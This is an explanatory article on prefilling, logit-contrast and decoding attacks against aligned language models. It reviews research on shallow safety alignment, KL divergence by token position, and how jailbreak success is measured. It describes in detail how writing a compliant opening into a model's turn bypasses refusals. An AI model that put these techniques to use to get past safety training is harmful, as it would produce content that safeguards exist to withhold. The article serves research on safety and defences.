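# Prefilling, logit contrast and decoding attacks that recover base-model behaviour from aligned language models

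## How a language model produces an answer, and what safety training changes

Prefilling, logit contrast and decoding attacks are ways to get a safety-trained language model to answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. They all work while the model is generating its answer. The attacker writes the opening words of the answer, combines the model's word probabilities with another model's, or changes the rule for picking words from those probabilities. The attacker does not retrain the target model and often does not reword the request. Researchers described most of the basic methods in 2023 and 2024, on models that are now old. It is still unclear how much of the original model remains after safety training and how easily a user can get at it.

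### Tokens, logits and decoding

A language model reads and writes tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

With three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Because of the exponential, adding to a token's logit multiplies its odds, and subtracting one model's log-probabilities from another's is equivalent to dividing their probabilities. Attacks that combine two models depend on this arithmetic.

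Decoding is the procedure that picks a token from the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after some adjustment. One adjustment is temperature, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. A high temperature flattens the distribution, so at temperature 2 the top token in the example falls from 67% to 51%. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

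Once the procedure has picked a token, it appends that token to the text and runs the model again. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train assistants, writes the probability of a whole sequence as a product of such steps. For an answer $y$ to a request $x$, that gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi$ is the model and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the answer tokens before position $t$. Every token therefore depends on the request and on whatever the answer already contains. The model cannot go back and delete a token. It can only write something afterwards that changes course.

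### A chat is one text

The model receives all the messages in a chat as a single sequence. Software called a chat template joins them, using special tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends and whether it belongs to the system, the user or the assistant. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, as Lambert shows, and the model continues from there until it produces an end marker.

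Prefilling requires only that somebody place a few words after that last marker. The model receives the same tokens as if it had written them itself, with no separate record of who wrote them, so it computes the same probabilities for what comes next.

Role markers are meant to identify who produced each part of a conversation, but a text's style can have more influence on how the model represents its role. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical web text wrapped in different role markers so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. They then tested the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening. The classifiers gave text in the style of the model's private reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct markers, 83% with no markers,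 and 85% when everything was marked as the user's.

A model can still infer from the text itself that it did not write some of the words in its turn, and recent models sometimes do. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected harmless either-or questions on which a model had a stable preference, then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into its turn. Asked afterwards whether anyone had tampered with its words, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9–35% of the insertions, depending on their position, and never flagged text it had written. Under the strongest questioning they tried, it flagged 95% of insertions into its reasoning. However, when the inserted text was the opening of its answer, the model both flagged the tampering and followed it in 28% of cases.

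This ability seems to come from the later stages of training. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, the spread of a model's next-token probabilities, in *From Simulation to Enaction*. Entropy was three to four times lower when trained assistants continued their own text than when they continued other text. For the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, entropy was almost the same on its assistant version's writing as on other models' writing. In a model whose developers had published each training stage, the gap first appeared when the model was trained on example conversations.

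### From base model to aligned model

Training begins with pre-training, in which the developer adjusts the model to give high probability to the actual next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents and may or may not answer a question it is given. In Lambert's example, a base model given a question about the capital of France may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if the text were a quiz.

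Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer keeps the next-token objective but applies it to example conversations, normally training only on the assistant's tokens so that the model learns to reply rather than to imitate users. Preference training then uses comparisons between whole answers. People or other models compare two answers to the same request, and the developer trains a reward model to give the preferred one a higher score. The standard version takes the probability that a judge prefers the first answer to be $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the first and second answers. Reinforcement learning then shifts the assistant towards answers that score well. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons.

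The same training teaches the model to refuse. In the example conversations, the assistant declines harmful requests, and in the comparisons, the preferred answers are those that decline. The result is an aligned model. By Lambert's account, the recipe current around ChatGPT's release used on the order of 10,000 example conversations, while Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million.

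Left alone, reinforcement learning would push the score as high as it could go, including by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, explains. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

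The objective is to find the model whose answers earn the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty for straying from the reference model. The number $\beta$ scales this penalty, so a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference. The objective has an exact solution, which logit contrast uses to reverse safety training.

The charge is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens,

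$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens: one that opens a refusal, one that opens a compliant answer, and one that opens anything else. On some harmful request the base model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the aligned model 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The divergence of the aligned model from the base model is

$$0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.2}+0.05\ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.5}+0.05\ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.3}\approx 1.354-0.115-0.090=1.149.$$

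Swapping the two models gives 1.39, so KL divergence depends on direction and is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If, further into the answer, the base model gave its three candidates probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the aligned model gave them 0.25, 0.45 and 0.3, the divergence there would be only 0.008, close to the zero that identical distributions give.

The divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token position, averaged over the answers the model would write. The objective limits this total but not how it is distributed across positions. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the divergence in the models examined was at the first few tokens.

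The formula also simplifies what happens in practice. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on logit contrast, uses the base model as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the reference is often the model after supervised fine-tuning, which has already moved away from the base without any penalty. According to *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), some recent methods that train on automatically checkable tasks omit the KL term to allow larger shifts. The objective therefore gives a reason to expect, but does not guarantee, that much of the base model's distribution survives wherever the reward does not push against it. That reason is weaker for a model that went through long reinforcement learning without the penalty.

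### Who controls decoding

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run the whole generation loop themselves, with no service in between that could refuse a request. They can write any tokens into the assistant's turn, read every logit, choose any decoding rule, and alter the probabilities before picking a token.

With a hosted model, the provider runs the loop and decides which parts to expose. Most users can only send messages. Programmers who use the provider's interface may also get a temperature setting, the probabilities of a few top tokens, or a way to write the start of the assistant's turn (prefilling). Qi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Anthropic offered prefilling as a way to steer its Claude models, which also made it available to attackers. Prefilling was still fairly common when Wang and colleagues found 22 models that accepted it through OpenRouter,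 a service that passes requests on to many providers.

Prefilling a hosted model therefore requires one permission from the provider. Logit contrast requires more access, because the method of Zhou and colleagues needs the full probability distribution over the vocabulary, at every step, from two models that share a vocabulary. In practice, these have been open-weight models, mostly pairs from the same family.

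### What "base-model behaviour" can mean

The claim that an attack recovers the base model's behaviour can refer to different things, and they need different evidence.

"Base-model behaviour" can mean the base model's next-token probabilities. In this sense, an attack succeeds if the attacked model's distribution matches the one the base model would have given, from some point in the answer onward. An experimenter who has both models can test this directly by measuring the KL divergence between their distributions.

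More often, recovering base-model behaviour means that the attacked model complies with harmful requests instead of refusing them. Attack papers usually measure this compliance, which does not imply that the model's probabilities match the base model's. Base models do not comply with everything. Qi and colleagues found that the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions, and that of Gemma-7B to 85.4%, as judged by the language model GPT-4. The rates for the aligned versions were 0% and 2.1%. An attack that got harmful answers to all 330 instructions would make the aligned model more compliant than its base version. Zhou and colleagues report such an overshoot, with a logit contrast that roughly doubled the harmfulness of the pre-trained models. They use "pre-trained" more broadly than usual, to include models that had learned to follow instructions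 but had no safety training.

Finally, it can mean the knowledge that a harmful answer would draw on. Neither refusal nor compliance shows whether a model has this knowledge, because it can refuse to share what it knows or comply at length and be wrong. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated scoring, human labellers rated whether the model went along with the request, and they could count instructions as harmful even if following them would fail. A high score under that rule is evidence about refusal but very little evidence of what the model knows.

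### Measuring whether an attack worked

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge rates the model's answer harmful. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model with written instructions. For $n$ requests $q_i$, with up to $K$ answers $y_{it}$ to each and a judge $J$ that returns 1 for success, a common form is

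$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[J(q_i,y_{it})=1 \text{ for some } t\le K\big].$$

Both $J$ and $K$ can move the result enormously.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open-weight models and scored the results in several ways to see how the judge affected them. One attack translated the request into a language with little training data. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases, or 96.0%. A language-model judge, which checked for refusal and then rated how specific and convincing each answer was, counted four, or 2.7%. The researchers also read 50 answers they had selected from one of the models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, without refusing or giving any help.

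An attack's measured success also depends on the number of attempts. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply this to a published comparison in which one method had 392 answers per request to choose from and the other had one. A 1% chance per try becomes 98% over 392 tries. The success rates reported for the two methods estimated different quantities, so the gap between them could not show which attack was stronger.

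Judge errors do not cancel out either. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of the real successes and a fraction FPR of the failures, then the expected score on single attempts is $\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%. A judge that is 80% accurate on each scores one at 46% and the other at 60%, because most of its errors on the first are missed successes and most of its errors on the second are failures flagged as successes.

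The accuracy of automatic judges depends on which answers they assess. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on the same human-labelled answers. The best agreed with people on 92.3% of one dataset and wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes. On a harder set that excluded outright refusals, only 64.7% of the successes reported by one widely used judge were real. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used 6,642 human labels and found that judges performed only slightly better than chance on average. That audit covered only answers that an automatic judge had already marked as harmful, which excludes the easy refusals, so its result is not an error rate over all answers. These are the answers that determine a reported success rate, however, and the judges' errors on them tended to inflate it. Comparisons within a single experiment, with the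 same requests, judge and number of attempts, are more reliable than comparisons across papers, though an attack that garbles the model's output can still raise its score by causing the judge to make mistakes.

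## The finding that safety training changes mainly the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues found that safety training changes a model's probabilities mostly at the first few tokens of an answer, by just enough to produce a basic refusal. They called this shallow safety alignment. A model trained this way refuses reliably as long as it writes its own opening. Once an answer has started some other way, the model's predictions are close to those of the base model, which would often have complied.

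### Comparing the two models at each position

Qi and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B-Chat and the instruction-tuned Gemma-7B with their base versions on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. They wanted to see what the models predict deep inside a harmful answer, but aligned models rarely write such answers. They therefore had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its safeguards removed write one for each instruction.

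They then fed every answer to both models. At each position $k$ they computed

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

and averaged over the 330 answers. Neither model chooses any tokens in this procedure. Both read the same harmful text up to position $k$ and give their probabilities for the next token. At the first position they have seen only the request, and the aligned model puts most of its probability on a refusal. At the twentieth they have also read 19 tokens of somebody complying. For both families, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on.

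The refusals were very uniform. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the benchmark with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable". Training that raised the probability of two or three such phrases would therefore have produced almost all the refusals a tester sees.

Fine-tuning that undoes safety training also has its largest effect on the first few tokens. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the model's errors, the gradients used to adjust its weights, and the changes in its probabilities were all largest at those positions. Unlike the decoding attacks, this one changes the weights, but it took only six updates to raise the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

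### Giving a base model the opening of a refusal

If an aligned model's safety comes mostly from how its answers begin, a base model should become much safer when its answers begin the same way. Qi and colleagues tested this by starting the base models' answers with a refusal prefix and letting the models continue. For three of the prefixes, the table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

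| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Even without safety training, these models had learned from ordinary text that people who decline to do something do not usually go on to do it. The prefix's wording matters because "but I cannot" leaves few natural continuations except a refusal, while an apology alone leaves many. With the most effective prefix, base Gemma gave harmful answers less often than aligned Gemma did without one (2.1%).

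The test shows that changing only the first few tokens would be enough to make a model look safe on direct requests. The evidence that developers' training made only that change comes from the KL curve, not from this test. The scoring also favours the base models, because GPT-4 judged whether the output was harmful, and an answer that drifted into irrelevant text would pass as easily as a clear refusal.

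### Ordinary answers

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues had already found a similar pattern without looking at harmful text. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 1,000 instructions, mostly ordinary ones, and had it answer with greedy decoding. At every position, they showed the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token that the aligned model had chosen. That token was the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%.

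The remaining positions, which the researchers called "shifted", made up less than 10% of the total for three pairs of models, including two whose assistants had received only supervised fine-tuning. Many of the shifted tokens were stylistic, such as greetings, "However" and words that open a list. Tokens used in refusals and warnings, such as "cannot" and "sorry", were also common. The KL divergence between the two models fell as the answers went on, and soon after the fifth token the aligned model's choice ranked, on average, within the base model's top five.

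Lin and colleagues took this as evidence that alignment training mainly teaches a style of answering. However, a small share of tokens can determine the rest. In a 300-token answer, 7.8% is about 23 tokens, and one "cannot" near the start is enough to turn help into refusal. The base model was also given text that the aligned model had written. By the tenth token, it had nine tokens of an assistant's answer to continue, so some of its agreement came from imitation, as with the refusal prefixes.

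### The margin between refusing and complying

KL divergence does not show whether a difference favours refusal. For the first token, Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, measured this directly. They made lists of tokens that typically open a refusal and tokens that typically open a compliant answer. The gap is the highest logit on the refusal list minus the highest on the compliant list:

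$$\Delta_0=\max_{i\in \text{refusal}} z_i-\max_{j\in\text{affirmative}} z_j.$$

At zero the two leading tokens are equally likely. Each additional unit multiplies the odds in favour of refusal by about 2.7.

Li and Liu computed the gap for 520 harmful prompts on three small aligned models and their base versions. From base to aligned model, the median gap rose from −3.8 to 1.5 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 0.8 to 12.7 for Llama-3.2-1B, and from 2.4 to 14.8 for Gemma-2-2B. For Llama, the odds rose from about 2 to 1 to more than 300,000 to 1. The gap was larger in the aligned model on 97.5–99.8% of prompts, depending on the model.

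Two of the three base models already leaned towards refusal at the median, so training amplified an existing preference. That lean may partly come from the set-up, because Li and Liu used the aligned model's chat template for both the base and aligned models, and a base model trained on assistant conversations from the web may respond to the format. The gap was also measured only at the first token, so it shows how strongly training can affect that token but not how much it affects later ones.

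### What the KL curve cannot show

The aligned and base models can still differ after the curve falls. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that it fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B on HEx-PHI requests. At 1.8, the tokens that the aligned model favours are typically six times as likely under it as under the base model. At 0.5, they are still about 1.6 times as likely.

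A remainder of that size adds up over a long text. If the divergence stayed at 0.5 after the first five tokens of a 300-token answer, those five would contribute about 9 to the total and the other 295 nearly 150. The early peak therefore need not account for most of the total, although Qi and colleagues describe it as the place where training used most of its KL "budget". Their curve also does not measure how training used that budget, because it comes from harmful answers that a different model wrote. The penalty in reinforcement learning averages over answers that the model writes itself, which for harmful requests are nearly all refusals.

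Small differences at each position can still change behaviour substantially. Suppose that at each position in a harmful answer the aligned model has a 2% chance of breaking off to refuse, and the base model a 0.1% chance. This adds only about 0.04 to the divergence at each position, which would be hard to see on a curve that starts near 2. Over 100 tokens, however, the aligned model would break off 87% of the time and the base model less than 10%. Researchers therefore have to let a model continue to find out whether it recovers. When Qi and colleagues did so, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied opening got longer, which is better evidence of shallowness than the low divergence at later positions.

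Part of the decline is probably unrelated to safety. As a text gets longer, its context narrows down the next token, which leaves less room for two models' predictions to differ. Lin and colleagues saw the decline on mostly ordinary instructions. Bach and colleagues counted the tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did. After a harmful request and a compliant opening, the count fell by 22%, from 45 at the first positions to 35 from about the fifteenth onward. For ordinary instructions it fell by 17%, from 30 to 25. This comparison paired base Llama 3.1 with aligned Llama 3, so some of the difference between the models may come from the change of version.

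The curve is also an average over one set of texts, so it would smooth out a sharp difference that appeared at a different point in each answer. It combines the effects of all the training between the base and aligned models, including training to follow instructions and use a chat format. The best-known version covers 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024.

### Why training data would produce this

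Qi and colleagues begin their explanation with the examples used in supervised fine-tuning. People who write refusals for these examples refuse from the start, since it would be unnatural to write several sentences of harmful instructions and then stop. The model therefore sees almost no examples of refusing after a harmful answer has begun.

Reinforcement learning could in principle teach the model what to do after a harmful start, because it scores answers that the model generates. But by the time it is applied, the model usually opens with a refusal. If one answer in a thousand starts harmfully, only that answer shows how the model continues from such a start. The reward is already high, so training provides little signal for changing later tokens.

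An experiment in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) supports the part about examples. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on refusals to harmful requests. In one version, each refusal directly followed the request. In the other, it followed part of a harmful answer, which gave the model examples of recovery. When the researchers then supplied a short harmful opening, the first model gave harmful answers 75.3% of the time and the second 3.8%.

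The comparisons used in preference training may add to the effect. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by a separate group (Qi, Qiu and colleagues), reports that the difference between the preferred answer and the rejected one often lies in the early tokens. When one answer refuses and the other complies, a reader could usually choose between them after the first sentence.

### The argument from confident continuation

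Lyu and colleagues go further and try to prove that training mainly changes the model's predictions for the opening, even when the example refusal is hundreds of tokens long. They argue that a base model that has read the start of a refusal can already predict the rest confidently. The later tokens therefore produce little error, and training makes large changes only where there is error.

The proof assumes that after some position $t_c$ the base model is almost certain of each next token in the training answers:

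$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{\le t})>1-\epsilon \quad\text{for all } t>t_c,$$

where $\epsilon$ is small. It then looks at how the softmax reacts to a change in the logits. Raising logit $i$ changes the probability of token $j$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_i}=p_j\big(\mathbf{1}[i=j]-p_i\big).$$

When one token has nearly all the probability, these rates are all close to zero. Lyu and colleagues show that their squares sum to less than $2\epsilon$. If changing the model's weights can move the logits at a rate of at most $C$, then the probabilities at late positions change with the weights at a rate below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$.

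Next they apply this to the training loss. The late tokens' combined contribution to the gradient is at most

$$C\,\frac{\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}\,(T-t_c),$$

where $T$ is the length of the answer. One update therefore changes the late probabilities only slightly, which leaves the model almost as confident as before, and the same reasoning applies to the next update. After $K$ updates the late positions are still close to the base model. The argument covers supervised fine-tuning and a form of preference training that works directly on pairs of answers.

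The steps are sound given the assumption, but the assumption is far from what the researchers measured. They had Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B predict the tokens of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. Confidence rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off. The researchers argue that values around 0.5 are high for open-ended text, which is fair because there are many ways to phrase a sentence. But in the proof, a confidence of 0.5 means $\epsilon=0.5$, so the sum of squares must be less than 1, which is true of every probability distribution. For a choice between two tokens, the softmax is most sensitive at 50:50, where the sum is 0.25, compared with 0.0004 at 99:1.

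The bound also grows with the length of the answer. Even at 99% confidence, 300 late tokens could contribute up to about $43C$, while a single early token can contribute at most about $1.4C$. The bound is therefore too loose to show that the early tokens dominate.

There is a further difficulty in the theorem about repeated updates. It requires the step size $\eta$ to satisfy

$$\eta\le\frac{\sqrt{\epsilon_0+\varepsilon_2}-\sqrt{\epsilon_0}}{\alpha K G},$$

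where $\epsilon_0$ is the base model's initial uncertainty, $\varepsilon_2$ is the change permitted at late positions, $G$ limits the size of the gradient and $\alpha$ depends on the other limits. Since there are $K$ steps, this caps the total distance that the weights can travel. Take a model that is 99% confident and a permitted late change of 0.1. If the same limit $C$ applies to early tokens, the cap keeps their probabilities from changing by more than about 0.16. Taking a refusal from 20% to 90% requires a change of at least 0.7. The condition guarantees that late positions stay put by keeping the whole model nearly still, and the paper takes the success of training at the early positions as given.

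The conclusion would have better support if it assumed that the example refusals continue in about the same mixture of ways as the base model would continue them. Supervised training raises a token's logit when the token is more frequent in the examples than the model predicts, and lowers it when the token is less frequent. Under this assumption, the increases and decreases cancel on average, even where no token is more than 50% likely. The refusal-prefix test makes the assumption plausible, although it recorded only whether the continuations were harmful. A proper test would compare base models' continuations with developers' actual refusals, word by word.

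Another of the paper's experiments gives stronger support to the central idea that a model tends to continue what it has begun. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal, and Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B then gave harmful answers more than 75% of the time. Recent text can therefore redirect an answer well past the first few tokens, even when the model has already written a long refusal.

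### When the opening settles the outcome

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) gives a different argument, which applies to reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. The argument requires only that the early tokens determine whether the answer will be harmful, so it holds even when the model does not assign high probability to the words it produces.

Let $h_t$ be the harm to expect from an answer, given its first $t$ tokens. Young proves that the gradient of expected harm is a sum over positions,

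$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{harm}]=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The covariance asks whether tokens that lead to more harm are also the ones that a given change in the weights would make more likely. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing. So if the first $k$ tokens fix the outcome, no later position receives any signal from the harm score, and the KL penalty holds those positions near the base model.

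A numerical example illustrates the sampling argument of Qi and colleagues. Suppose a model starts by complying half the time. A refusal is harmless, and a compliant start leads to a harmful answer unless the model breaks off at the sixth token, which it does one time in five. Expected harm is 0.4 before the model writes anything, then 0 after a refusal or 0.8 after a compliant start. Young uses the variance in expected harm that each position adds to measure how much that position determines the outcome. The variance is 0.16 at the first token, 0.08 at the sixth and zero elsewhere. Once training has reduced compliant starts to 1% of answers, these values fall to about 0.006 and 0.002. The model still breaks off only one time in five after a compliant start, and training has almost no signal left to raise that rate.

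Young's conclusion that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well developers optimise them, is too strong for real models. The gradient is exactly zero only if the opening completely determines the outcome, and in the example the sixth token receives a signal while the model still often complies. How much a model learns to recover from compliant openings before it stops producing them depends on how training proceeds. The result also concerns a single prompt and a fixed measure of harm, and it does not cover supervised fine-tuning.

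Young's appendix shows that KL curves can include a noticeable divergence late in the answer that is unrelated to harm. A transformer, the type of neural network used in these models, uses the same weights at every position, so changing them to improve the first token also disturbs predictions at the hundredth. Young predicts that aligned models will differ from their base versions at late positions without being any more likely to return to a refusal. Young proposes measuring both the divergence and the likelihood of returning to a refusal, to separate useful late changes from incidental ones, but reports no experiments.

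### The incomplete-learning account

Bach and colleagues argue that gradients weaken with position in any model that generates one token at a time. One reason they give is that later tokens depend on a longer context, which dilutes the signal. The other is that early tokens influence all the predictions after them, so the parts of the model that process them receive signals from many positions, while a late token affects only its own prediction.

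The dilution argument fits poorly with how transformers learn, because the error at every position passes back through the same number of layers and acts on the same weights. The other reason is partly right, since later errors do flow back to the model's processing of earlier tokens. But this teaches the model to process early tokens in a way that helps it predict later ones, and the late predictions are still trained. Both reasons would also apply to pre-training, which uses the same next-token loss, yet base models generally get better at predicting a text as it goes on. The account would need something specific to safety training to explain why it affects late positions less.

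The paper's evidence, the KL curve and the counts of favoured tokens, describes the finished model rather than the gradients that produced it. Qi and colleagues also measured gradients by position while fine-tuning an aligned model on harmful answers, and found them largest at the tokens where the model's errors were largest. This would be expected if gradients grow with prediction error, so it doesn't separately support an effect of position.

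An experiment by Bach and colleagues is more informative about the late tokens. They ran the aligned Llama-3.1-8B beside its base version, and wherever the base model favoured a token more strongly than the aligned model did, they lowered that token's logit in proportion to the difference. This exaggerates the changes that alignment training made. The success rate of prefilling with a short opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The aligned model must therefore have kept some tendency to refuse after the harmful opening, which was too weak to prevail until it was amplified. That counts against the idea that all remaining differences are incidental. However, the supplied opening was only a few tokens long, so the result concerns positions just beyond the start, and Young's prediction could still hold deeper into an answer.

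### Measurements on newer models

*SAVeR²* (2026) shows that the shape of the curve depends on how a model was trained. It describes a method for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The KL divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the responses to safety-related requests and low on general ones. The general requests are a useful control, which the original curve lacked, because they show that the training did not simply shift everything the model writes. The high divergence could still partly reflect a new way of reasoning, so it does not measure how well the model would recover from a harmful opening.

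Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to assess the user's intent, state a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. They compared each trained model with one without this training that was instructed to use the same format. The divergence between the two was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and faded during the reply. The reference models had already been through instruction training, so the comparison measures what the new training added rather than the distance from a pre-trained model.

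The location of the peak supports the view that safety depends on the point where the model commits to answering or refusing. Older chat models did this in the first word or two of the answer, but a model that deliberates first can do it much later. Ma and colleagues found that forcing the decision to be a refusal produced a safe reply in every case, even before they trained the model, much as a refusal prefix had made base models safer. Removing the decision step from the format reduced safety more than any other change they tried.

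*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the effect of a token's position from that of the token itself, by subtracting the average divergence at the positions where each token appears. The simple curve doesn't separate these effects, which is a weakness because words such as "Sorry" tend to occur in the first position of an answer. However, the study compared versions of Qwen3-0.6B with a copy that had a safety prompt, not with a pre-trained base model.

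Outside researchers cannot make these measurements on hosted models such as Claude or GPT, because the developers do not release the base versions. The available evidence for those models comes from how they continue an answer when someone else has written the start of it.

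## Fixing the first words of the answer

If safety training acts mainly on the start of an answer, an attacker can avoid much of its effect by writing the start. In prefilling, the attacker fixes the first $k$ tokens of the answer, $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_k$, and the model begins sampling at token $k+1$:

$$y_{k+1}\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{1:k}).$$

The model therefore never chooses the first words of its answer, which is where it would normally refuse. The request, the weights and the decoding rule stay the same. *J-Anchor* (2026), a paper on a defence, distinguishes short openings, such as a sentence agreeing to help, from "deep" prefills that are several sentences long or contain part of the answer.

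### Why a refusal becomes improbable

The chance of a harmful answer depends on how the answer may begin and on what follows each beginning:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x)=\sum_{s}\pi(s\mid x)\,P(\text{harm}\mid x,s),$$

where $s$ runs over all possible openings of $k$ tokens. Safety training can reduce this sum by making compliant openings rare, or by teaching the model to turn back after one. Suppose a model opens compliantly once in 1,000 answers and then gives a harmful answer 70% of the time, while its other openings lead to no harm. Asked normally, it gives harmful answers 0.07% of the time. When an attacker supplies the compliant opening, the rate is 70%.

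The 70% reflects behaviour the model already had. A base model has learned that people who agree to explain something usually go on to explain it, and the KL curve suggests that safety training often leaves its predictions for later words nearly unchanged.

The model still represents the request as harmful after prefilling. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, trained a classifier to recognise harmful requests from a model's internal activations at the end of the request. The supplied opening comes after that point, so it cannot change those activations. On four small models, the requests that prefilling turned from refusal to compliance scored 0.91–0.98 on average, where 1 means certainly harmful. Requests the models refused without prefilling scored about the same. Prefilling still reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals from 100% to 3%.

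Kwon then tested how the opening keeps its influence. Transformers draw on earlier tokens through attention, and Kwon blocked attention to the supplied opening while the model wrote its next few tokens. In aligned Qwen2.5-1.5B, harmful content fell from 51% of answers to 18%, and refusals rose from 3% to 24%. As a control, Kwon blocked the same amount of attention to other parts of the text, which changed almost nothing. In the base version, blocking attention to the opening reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, and the control again had no effect. A base model has no safety training for the opening to suppress, so Kwon concludes that prefilling works mainly through the ordinary tendency to continue a text.

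However, some tendency to refuse remains. After the block, the aligned model moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal tokens as the base model did. When Kwon used a weaker opening, 41 of 70 requests were still refused, and requests with higher harm scores were somewhat more likely to be refused. The remaining tendency to refuse therefore seems to counteract the opening, but a strong opening nearly always overcomes it. These experiments used small models, and Kwon detected refusals by matching phrases.

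### The first experiments

Some early attacks searched for text to add to a request so that the model would begin by agreeing, which could take an hour or two per request. Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, pointed out that the user of an open-weight model can write the agreement into the start of the model's answer. They used a base model to generate these openings, which took about a second each.

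One study tested 485 harmful requests on aligned Llama-2 and Vicuna models, using two sets of openings for the model's answers. The first set only agreed to help. The second set, called priming attacks, also began the requested content, because a model that has already started to comply should be less likely to switch to refusing.

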